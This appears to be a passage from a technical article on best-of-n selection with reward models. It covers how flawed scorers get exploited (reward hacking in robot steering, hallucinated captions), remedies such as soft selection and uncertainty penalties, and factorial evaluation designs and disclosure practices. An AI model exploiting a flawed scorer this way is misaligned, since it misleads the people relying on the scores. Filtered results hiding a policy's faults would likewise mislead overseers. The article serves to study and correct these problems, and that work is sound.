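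Their theorem that any bounded measure of quality has a single peak or trough is too broad. Suppose the good outputs are those ranked between 0.3 and 0.8 and between 0.97 and 0.999, and all others are bad. The share of selected outputs that are good is 53% at $n=1$, 61% at $n=2$, 36% at $n=10$, 86% at $n=100$ and 37% at $n=1000$. A developer who stopped when the share first fell would choose two candidates, although about 116 would be best. Such scorers may be uncommon, but they are mathematically possible, so a developer should test a range of values of $n$ and not assume that the first peak is the only one.

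The threshold also depends on how the developer measures quality. Earlier theoretical work had found that best-of-n makes poor use of a flawed scorer when the goal is the highest average quality. Sriraman and Block found it close to optimal because they measured the win rate, which ignores the size of a mistake. If 1% of the selected outputs are disastrous, they can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point but average quality by any amount. Best-of-n therefore looks better in win-rate tests, the kind developers usually report. Average harm would be a more sensible measure for a system that gives medical advice.

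### Scorers that choose the wrong output

A scorer can go wrong because of the examples it learned to tell apart. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a scorer for image captions without human votes. One version used captions written by people as good examples and the policy's captions for the same images as bad examples. In every best-of-n test, when this scorer chose among the policy's own captions, it picked the more *hallucinated* one, meaning the one that mentioned more things not in the image.

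The human and machine captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the scorer learned all of these differences. In training, the captions with human length and style were also the more accurate ones. In a best-of-n batch, where every caption comes from the machine, the one that most resembles human writing may not be the most accurate. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their main version by making each bad example from a good one, for instance by changing a red fence to a blue one.

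The first scorer did worse than chance on a benchmark, so benchmark testing would have shown that it was poor. But benchmarks were of little use for choosing among better scorers. Two versions trained on different halves of the same data had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Across the scorers in the study, benchmark rank did not predict best-of-n results. This conflicts with the close correlation RewardBench 2 found for text, though the tasks and types of scorer differ.

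In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues reported in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* that selection both hid and amplified reward hacking in the same robot experiment. A policy proposed several short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress, and a simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers put known errors into the scorer without changing the policy, either by adding about 10 centimetres of noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the scorer's simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

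The experiment covered 60 task settings, each run ten times. With an accurate simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, safe completion rose to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. More candidates still helped overall, but the simulators' errors eliminated almost half of the gain in safe completion and about four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

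On some tasks, violations instead rose with more candidates. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulated arm was too weak, they rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. These cases are less convincing than the overall figures, because Khattar and colleagues chose them to show the effect and ran each task only ten times.

Their analysis of single decisions is stronger evidence. They applied a strict safety filter that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then took the most promising of the rest. Any unsafe action that got through was one the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe. Using the same saved situations and the noisy simulator, they counted 95 such actions when choosing from five candidates and 161 when choosing from 75. A larger pool gave more chances to pick a violation that the simulator couldn't predict. Requiring a higher predicted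 safety score wouldn't help, because these actions already had the highest score.

### Remedies for best-of-n

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues' program HedgeTune estimates the hacking threshold from a sample of outputs that have both a score and a measure of true quality. A developer needs to collect the quality measurements only once, from people or from a judge too expensive to run on every candidate. The estimate is only as accurate as those measurements, and it will be too high if the judges miss the fault.

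Another option is to make the choice less strict. *Soft best-of-n* picks candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. At values in between, an output with an inflated score has a good chance of being chosen but no guarantee. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a scorer that was right except in the top 5% of the ranking, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, true quality was around 10% higher under soft selection with the best $\lambda$ than under best-of-n.

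The robots also benefited, though the best setting depended on the simulator's fault. With 75 candidates and an arm that was too weak in the simulator, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. With noisy object positions, the increase was smaller, from 44.5% to 45.8%. Khattar and colleagues also tried reweighting the safety and progress scores. This helped in one group of tasks but made results worse overall when the simulated arm was too weak.

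Sriraman and Block propose a variant that is even easier to run. The program draws $N$ candidates, keeps the top-scoring share $1/M$ of them and picks one of those at random. With $N=64$ and $M=16$, it picks from the top four. If the policy produces a failure on 1% of draws and the scorer ranks it first, judges see that failure on 16% of prompts, compared with 47% for best-of-64. With several thousand candidates, the rate stays at 16%, while ordinary best-of-n would show the failure almost every time. The variant doesn't save computing, because best-of-16 shows the same failure on 15% of prompts with 16 candidates instead of 64. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to stay more popular except where developers need a guarantee that more candidates won't hurt.

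All of these methods limit the scorer's influence on the choice, so they also lose some of its useful information. Yu and colleagues instead try to identify the scores that deserve less trust, using a three-step method called *caution*.

1. Have the policy write answers to ordinary training questions.
2. Train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of those answers.
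3. At selection time, subtract a penalty from each candidate's score in proportion to the small network's error on it.

The network makes small errors on familiar kinds of answers and large ones on strange answers, where the reward model is also more likely to be wrong. On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6% and accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. Larger versions of the network reproduced the representations more accurately but gave worse selections, apparently because they were accurate on strange answers too.

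On the harder sets of questions, the penalty worked better without the reward model. At 512 candidates on BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone got 1.7%, the combination got 11.0%, and the penalty alone, which picks the most ordinary answer, got 22.1%. So the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't fix the model. Because it penalises anything unusual, it might also reject an answer that is unusual because it is better, though this risk is smaller for school maths than for fiction.

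Developers can also repair the scorer. Kim and colleagues check whether an image's score is specific to its prompt. For a prompt asking for two dogs, their method also scores the image against prompts for three dogs or three cats, and lowers the score if those prompts fit nearly as well. It combines the adjusted scores of ImageReward and PickScore. People compared the pictures selected this way with those selected by either reward model alone. The new method's pictures matched the prompt better two to three times as often as they matched it worse, and were about as attractive or slightly less so.

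Li and colleagues retrained their caption scorer on mistakes that automatic checks had found in the policy's own best-of-n candidates. Selecting captions with the new scorer reduced hallucination by 5.1 points on a standard measure compared with the original caption models, even though the scorer did worse on benchmarks. This retraining addresses the cause most directly, because the scorer learns about the candidates it will have to rank, but it works only for faults that the checks can find.

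### Reading a filtered result

A filter can hide harm as well as real improvement. Suppose training raises a policy's failure rate from 5% to 30%, and the scorer detects every failure. The developer might then accurately report that people found nothing wrong with the tuned system's best-of-10 outputs. That report would not be evidence that the policy itself was free of reward hacking or other faults, and people who ran it without the filter would get six times as many failures as before training.

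Selection can also make training look harmful when it helped. Suppose an untuned policy has a fault on 2% of its draws, training cuts this to 1%, and the scorer ranks faulty outputs first. The developer shows judges single outputs from the untuned policy and the best of 64 from the tuned one. The judges find the fault on 2% of prompts before tuning and 47% after it, so training appears to have made the fault more than 20 times as common, even though it halved the rate per draw. If the developer had also shown the best of 64 from the untuned policy, the judges would have found the fault on 73% of prompts.

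## Comparisons that separate training from selection

Comparing single outputs from an untuned policy with the best of 64 from a tuned one can't show whether training or selection made the difference. To separate the two effects, judges also need to see single outputs from the tuned policy and the best of 64 from the untuned one, all for the same prompts. Statisticians call testing all four combinations a *factorial design* and use it when the effect of one factor may depend on the other.

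### The four cells

Suppose judges compare each kind of output with a reference, which is another random output from the untuned policy. They prefer the output under test this often:

| | One random output | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned policy | 50% | 68% |
| Tuned policy | 58% | 70% |

The 70% is invented. The other figures match WebGPT's, and Nakano and colleagues also found that tuning added little once selection was in place.

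With $Q(\pi, n)$ again standing for judged quality on the Bradley–Terry scale, the cells give three kinds of quantity:

$$\text{training gain at } n = Q(\text{tuned}, n) - Q(\text{untuned}, n)$$

$$\text{selection gain for policy } \pi = Q(\pi, n) - Q(\pi, 1)$$

$$\text{interaction} = \text{training gain at } n - \text{training gain at } 1$$

The *interaction* is how much selection changes the benefit of training. It also equals the tuned policy's selection gain minus the untuned policy's. Converting the win rates to the Bradley–Terry scale gives these results:

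| Quantity | Difference | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training gain, single outputs | 0.32 | 58% |
| Training gain, best of 64 | 0.09 | 52% |
| Selection gain, untuned policy | 0.75 | 68% |
| Selection gain, tuned policy | 0.52 | 63% |
| Interaction | −0.23 | |

A developer who reported only the 70% would be reporting the combined gain of 0.85 from training and selection. Training accounts for 38% of that gain if it is added before selection, but only 11% if it is added after. Both figures are correct. The 38% matters to someone who will use single outputs, and the 11% matters to a company that already runs the filter and is deciding whether to pay for training.

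The 70% alone doesn't even show whether training helped. All of these cases produce it:

| Untuned, selected | Tuned, unselected | Tuned, selected | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 58% | 70% | Clear for single outputs, small after selection |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | None |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | The whole gain |
| 76% | 45% | 70% | Harmful with and without selection |

Converting win rates to the Bradley–Terry scale affects the estimated interaction between training and selection. If training alone and selection alone each won 80% of comparisons, adding the two 30-point gains to 50% would give an impossible win rate of 110%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, two gains of that size with no interaction give a combined win rate of 94%.

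A negative interaction means that training and selection provide partly the same improvement. A positive interaction is also possible, for example if training makes a policy's outputs more varied without making them worse on average. Nakano and colleagues suggest changing the goal of reinforcement learning to improve the best of several answers, which would aim for a positive interaction.

Small gains after selection take many votes to detect. A developer needs about 300 votes on separate prompts to have an 80% chance of telling a 58% win rate from 50%, and about 3,600 for 52.3%, the unrounded training gain after selection in this example. Comparing the two selected outputs directly is also more precise than comparing each with the reference and subtracting, because the subtraction combines the errors of two win rates.

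### Controls

A developer could run the comparison in five steps:

1. Choose prompts that appeared in neither the policy's training data nor the reward model's.
2. Draw 65 outputs per prompt from each policy, and set one aside at random.
3. Have the scorer rank the other 64 and take the top one.
4. Show judges the set-aside output and the top-ranked output from each policy, beside the reference, in random order and without labels.
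5. Keep every output and its score.

When researchers set one output aside at random, the selected and unselected cells differ only in how the output was chosen. Without this control, the cells can easily differ in other ways. Pombal and colleagues, for example, compared translations that a metric selected from 20 candidates with translations from greedy decoding, so the two sets could also differ in how the model had generated them. A random choice among the same 20 candidates would have isolated the effect of the metric.

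Choosing an output at random takes almost no extra work when a pool already exists. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) used ten machine-written versions of each plan for automatic evaluation. For the human evaluation, the researchers picked one of the ten at random and showed it to experts, mostly university data librarians.

If judges will compare the selected output directly with a random one, the random one should not come from the batch that the scorer ranks. With a perfect scorer and four candidates, the selected output beats a fresh draw 80% of the time. Against a random member of its own batch, its win rate is 87.5%, counting ties as half, because no member of the batch is better than the selected output. The problem is negligible at 64 candidates, and it disappears if judges rate each output separately or compare both with an outside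 reference.

A second scorer, trained on separate votes, helps to explain a negative interaction between tuning and selection. Nakano and colleagues gave two possible explanations for why tuning added little to selection: both methods used the same reward model, and tuning reduced the policy's variety. Repeating the selected cells with the second scorer could distinguish between these explanations. If it finds clearly better outputs among the tuned policy's candidates, the variety is still there and the original reward model can no longer detect it. If neither scorer finds clearly better outputs there, but both still do among the untuned policy's candidates, the tuned policy's candidates have probably become too similar.

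The second scorer needs to be trained on different votes, and preferably built from a different pretrained model, because reward models that share either tend to make the same mistakes. The prompts should differ too. Nakano and colleagues used separate sets of questions for imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and used about 5,500 of their comparisons only for evaluation.

Both policies also need the same $n$ and the same total compute, but these requirements can conflict because tuning may make outputs longer, which takes more compute. If results are reported at many values of $n$, a reader can match total compute instead. For example, if a tuned output takes twice as much compute as an untuned one, the reader can compare the tuned policy at $n=8$ with the untuned policy at $n=16$. Nichol and colleagues measured DALL-E with and without reranking, which gives two points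 on a curve of results against $n$.

### The whole curve from one pool

A developer doesn't need a new batch of outputs for every value of $n$. Suppose a policy writes $N$ outputs for a prompt, the scorer sorts them from lowest to highest, and $v_i$ is the judged value of output $i$ in that order. Then the expected judged value of best-of-n is

$$\hat A(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_i$$

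where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ outputs from $N$. Each such choice is a possible best-of-n batch. Output $i$ wins a batch only if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ outputs below it, which can happen in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ ways. The fraction is therefore the share of batches that output $i$ wins.

Take four outputs whose judged values are 4, 2, 7 and 6, in order of score. For $n=2$ there are six possible pairs. The lowest-scoring output wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three, so

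$$\hat A(2) = \tfrac{1}{6}(2) + \tfrac{2}{6}(7) + \tfrac{3}{6}(6) = 5.67$$

The same four judgements give 4.75 (their average) for $n=1$, 6.25 for $n=3$ and 6 for $n=4$. Quality peaks at three candidates because the scorer ranked the best output second.

This is the formula in an appendix to the WebGPT paper, with the judged value in place of the score from a second reward model. Nakano and colleagues developed it because the obvious method of drawing $n$ new answers for each estimate wastes answers and can't reuse them for other values of $n$. The formula is unbiased because any $n$ of the $N$ independent draws are as good a sample as $n$ new ones. If the judged value is 1 when the judge prefers an output to the reference and 0 otherwise, the curve shows win rates.

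The estimate gets noisier as $n$ approaches $N$. The top-scoring output has weight $n/N$, so at $n=N$ the result for each prompt depends on a single output. A pool a few times larger than the largest $n$ of interest avoids this. Estimates for different $n$ also share outputs, so their errors tend to be in the same direction.

Sorting a fully judged pool by judged value also shows what a perfect scorer would have achieved, and sorting it by another scorer's scores tests that scorer without new votes. Because the pool includes the low-scoring outputs that selection normally hides, it shows how often the policy fails.

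### Studies that come close

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and three human experts scored all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts graded half of the proofs for each problem and discussed any disagreements. The researchers then compared the proofs that several automatic graders chose. With 16 candidates, the proofs chosen by their best grader, ProofGrader, averaged 4.14. Those chosen by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label.

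The study has both baselines that a judged pool allows. The candidates' average score shows what random choice would achieve, and the "human oracle", which always picks the proof that the experts scored highest, shows the upper limit. The oracle averaged 4.62 at 16 candidates, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the correct-or-incorrect grader and the oracle. Measuring from random choice would be more informative, because the 78% depends on how weak the correct-or-incorrect grader was. The oracle's average is probably slightly too high, because the optimizer's curse also applies to expert scores.

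ProofGrader received a reference solution and the experts' marking scheme, which a scorer in a product usually wouldn't have. Ma and colleagues found, on a separate set of proofs, that an automatic grader became less accurate when it received a different marking scheme. So some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts comes from sharing their criteria. The study's proofs also all came from one policy, so it measures gains from selection but not from training.

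They estimated their curves by drawing random subsets of the 16 proofs. For graders that score each proof separately, the formula above would give the exact average over all subsets, if ties are broken at random. Random subsets are still useful for the knockout tournaments they also tested, because the winner depends on which proofs are paired.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, used random choice as the zero point of their scale. They were studying which pairs of answers to send to human labellers so that a reward model learns from fewer votes. To test the resulting reward models, they generated eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts once and had every reward model choose from the same eight. Two larger, public reward models acted as judges. If $\bar r$ is a judge's average score for the chosen answers, the reported improvement is

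$$100 \times \frac{\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r_{\text{old}}}{\bar r_{\text{old}} - \bar r_{\text{random}}}$$

The random score is the average over all eight answers, so it needs no random draws. Reusing the answers also prevents any method from winning because it got a better batch by chance. The paper's method did better than all five alternatives on average, though some confidence intervals included zero.

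A percentage like this can mislead when the old reward model barely beats random choice. If the old model gains 0.10 points over random and the new one gains 0.12, the improvement is 20%. If they gain 0.01 and 0.03, the difference is still 0.02 points, but the improvement is 200%. Reporting the two gains separately avoids the problem.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same data and built on the same base models. One is an ordinary scorer, and the other, PaTaRM, writes out criteria for each prompt before it gives a score. Matching them in this way means that a difference in their picks can't come from one having had more votes to learn from. Each scorer chose from eight answers. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter scorers when a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers:

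| Choice among eight answers | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.21 | 66.54 |
| Ordinary scorer | 14.66 | 76.52 |
| PaTaRM | 19.99 | 78.56 |

IFEval checks automatically whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, while GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. Compared with random choice, the ordinary scorer gained less than half a point on AlpacaEval but ten points on IFEval. Without the random-choice row, a reader would see only that PaTaRM beat the ordinary scorer on both tests and couldn't tell whether the ordinary scorer helped at all.

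Jian and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning against PaTaRM raised the average IFEval score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1 to 49.2 and that of Qwen3-14B from 89.0 to 90.9. But they ran the best-of-8 tests on other policies, so the paper has no results that combine training with selection. Running the best-of-8 test on the tuned and untuned versions of one policy would have measured the effects of training and selection separately and together, and on IFEval it would have needed no judges.

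### What to disclose

Most developers won't run all four cells for every announcement. They can still report enough for readers to know which cells they are comparing:

| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| $n$ for every system | Two policies can change places between best-of-4 and best-of-64 |
| The scorer, and whether the developer also tuned against it | A scorer may rank outputs less accurately after tuning against it |
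| The scorer's training data, including who voted | Judges who resemble those voters may share the scorer's errors |
| Which systems' outputs the scorer filtered | Selection on one side can produce a win without any training gain |
| Computing cost per output shown | Equal $n$ can hide very unequal costs |
| The discarded outputs and their scores | Others can add the random-choice control or test a different scorer |
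| Uncertainty across prompts | Many outputs for a few prompts give less information than their number suggests |

The last item is easy to get wrong. The proof study has 464 expert scores but only 29 problems. If differences in problem difficulty caused half of the variation in scores, the 464 scores would measure average quality about as precisely as 55 scores on separate problems. The usual solution is to resample whole prompts, with all their outputs, and recalculate the result each time.

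Existing templates for reporting human evaluations cover little about how a system selects its outputs. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a detailed form for human evaluations of language systems. Its questions about the system cover the type of input and output, the task and the languages, but not how the system chooses among candidate outputs. A separate question covers how the researchers selected outputs for the evaluation. The options are random selection, random selection balanced over certain properties, arbitrary selection by hand, selection by hand for variety, and "Other".

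A developer could fill in this form honestly and still mislead readers. If the developer picks 500 test questions at random and shows the best of 64 answers to each, "random" is a natural answer, since the 500 final answers are a random sample of what the filtered system produces. "Other" would be better, but the form doesn't prompt anyone to mention a scorer. Otani and colleagues' template for image generators has the same gap. Adding one question to both would fix this: "How many outputs did the system generate for each one shown, and what chose among them?"

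The datasheet covers uncertainty better because it includes requests for a statistical power calculation and a link to the script. It also has a place to link resources such as system outputs, where a developer could include the discarded candidates. Nakano and colleagues released 19,578 of their human comparisons, which lets others train a similar reward model. But the release contains only pairs, so it doesn't include the 63 answers rejected for each one selected.

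Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledged that completing the datasheet, a longer form, takes substantial effort. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) revised it to make the form clearer and the answers more consistent. But the essential facts about selection fit into two sentences of a paper: "Each policy wrote 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions. The reward model used in tuning, trained on 40,000 votes from our contractors, chose the one that judges saw."

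Developers can also commit to these details in a plan written before they collect any votes. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) adapts questions from the datasheet, including how the researchers will select outputs, for such a plan. The plan should name $n$, the scorer and the main comparison, which would prevent a developer from trying several values of $n$ on human judges and reporting only the one with the best result.

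### Judging costs and a cheaper version

For images, the votes are affordable. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per rating and collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours, so the ratings cost $750 before any platform fees. At the same price and speed, the full range of designs for 1,000 prompts would cost:

| Design, with one rating per image | Ratings | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells | 4,000 | $200 | 8 hours |
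| All of 16 images from each policy | 32,000 | $1,600 | 64 hours |
| All of 64 images from each policy | 128,000 | $6,400 | 256 hours |

Long answers take much more time to judge. A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, so comparing three cells with the reference on 1,000 questions would take about 500 hours. Judging 64 answers to each question from each of two policies would take more than 21,000 hours.

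With a fixed number of votes, adding prompts is usually better than collecting several votes on each output. Otani and colleagues did find that results were unstable with only a few ratings per image, and in some samples Stable Diffusion scored higher than real photographs at matching the caption. But that test used just 13 captions, so there were few images over which to average out differences between raters.

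Fewer human votes are needed if a separate reward model scores the whole pool and people judge only the four cells. Nakano and colleagues estimated their curve over $n$ this way, and the predictions matched human preferences well up to 64 candidates. But they expected the predictions to become too optimistic at larger $n$, and they found the reward model reliable only for policies that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning. Human votes are therefore needed most in the tuned half of the design.

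A developer can also estimate the whole curve by having people judge only a sample of each pool. With 64 outputs sorted by score, they could judge the top output (rank 64) and one random output from each of three groups: ranks 1–32, 33–56 and 57–63. Each judged output represents its group, so the developer multiplies its term in the formula by the group's size. The estimate is noisier but still unbiased. This reduces the ratings per policy from 64 to four, which cuts the cost for images from $6,400 to $400.

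A developer who has already compared the best of 64 tuned outputs with single untuned ones can measure the training gain with even less work by comparing one random output from each policy. This takes about 300 votes to detect a gain like WebGPT's and needs no scorer.
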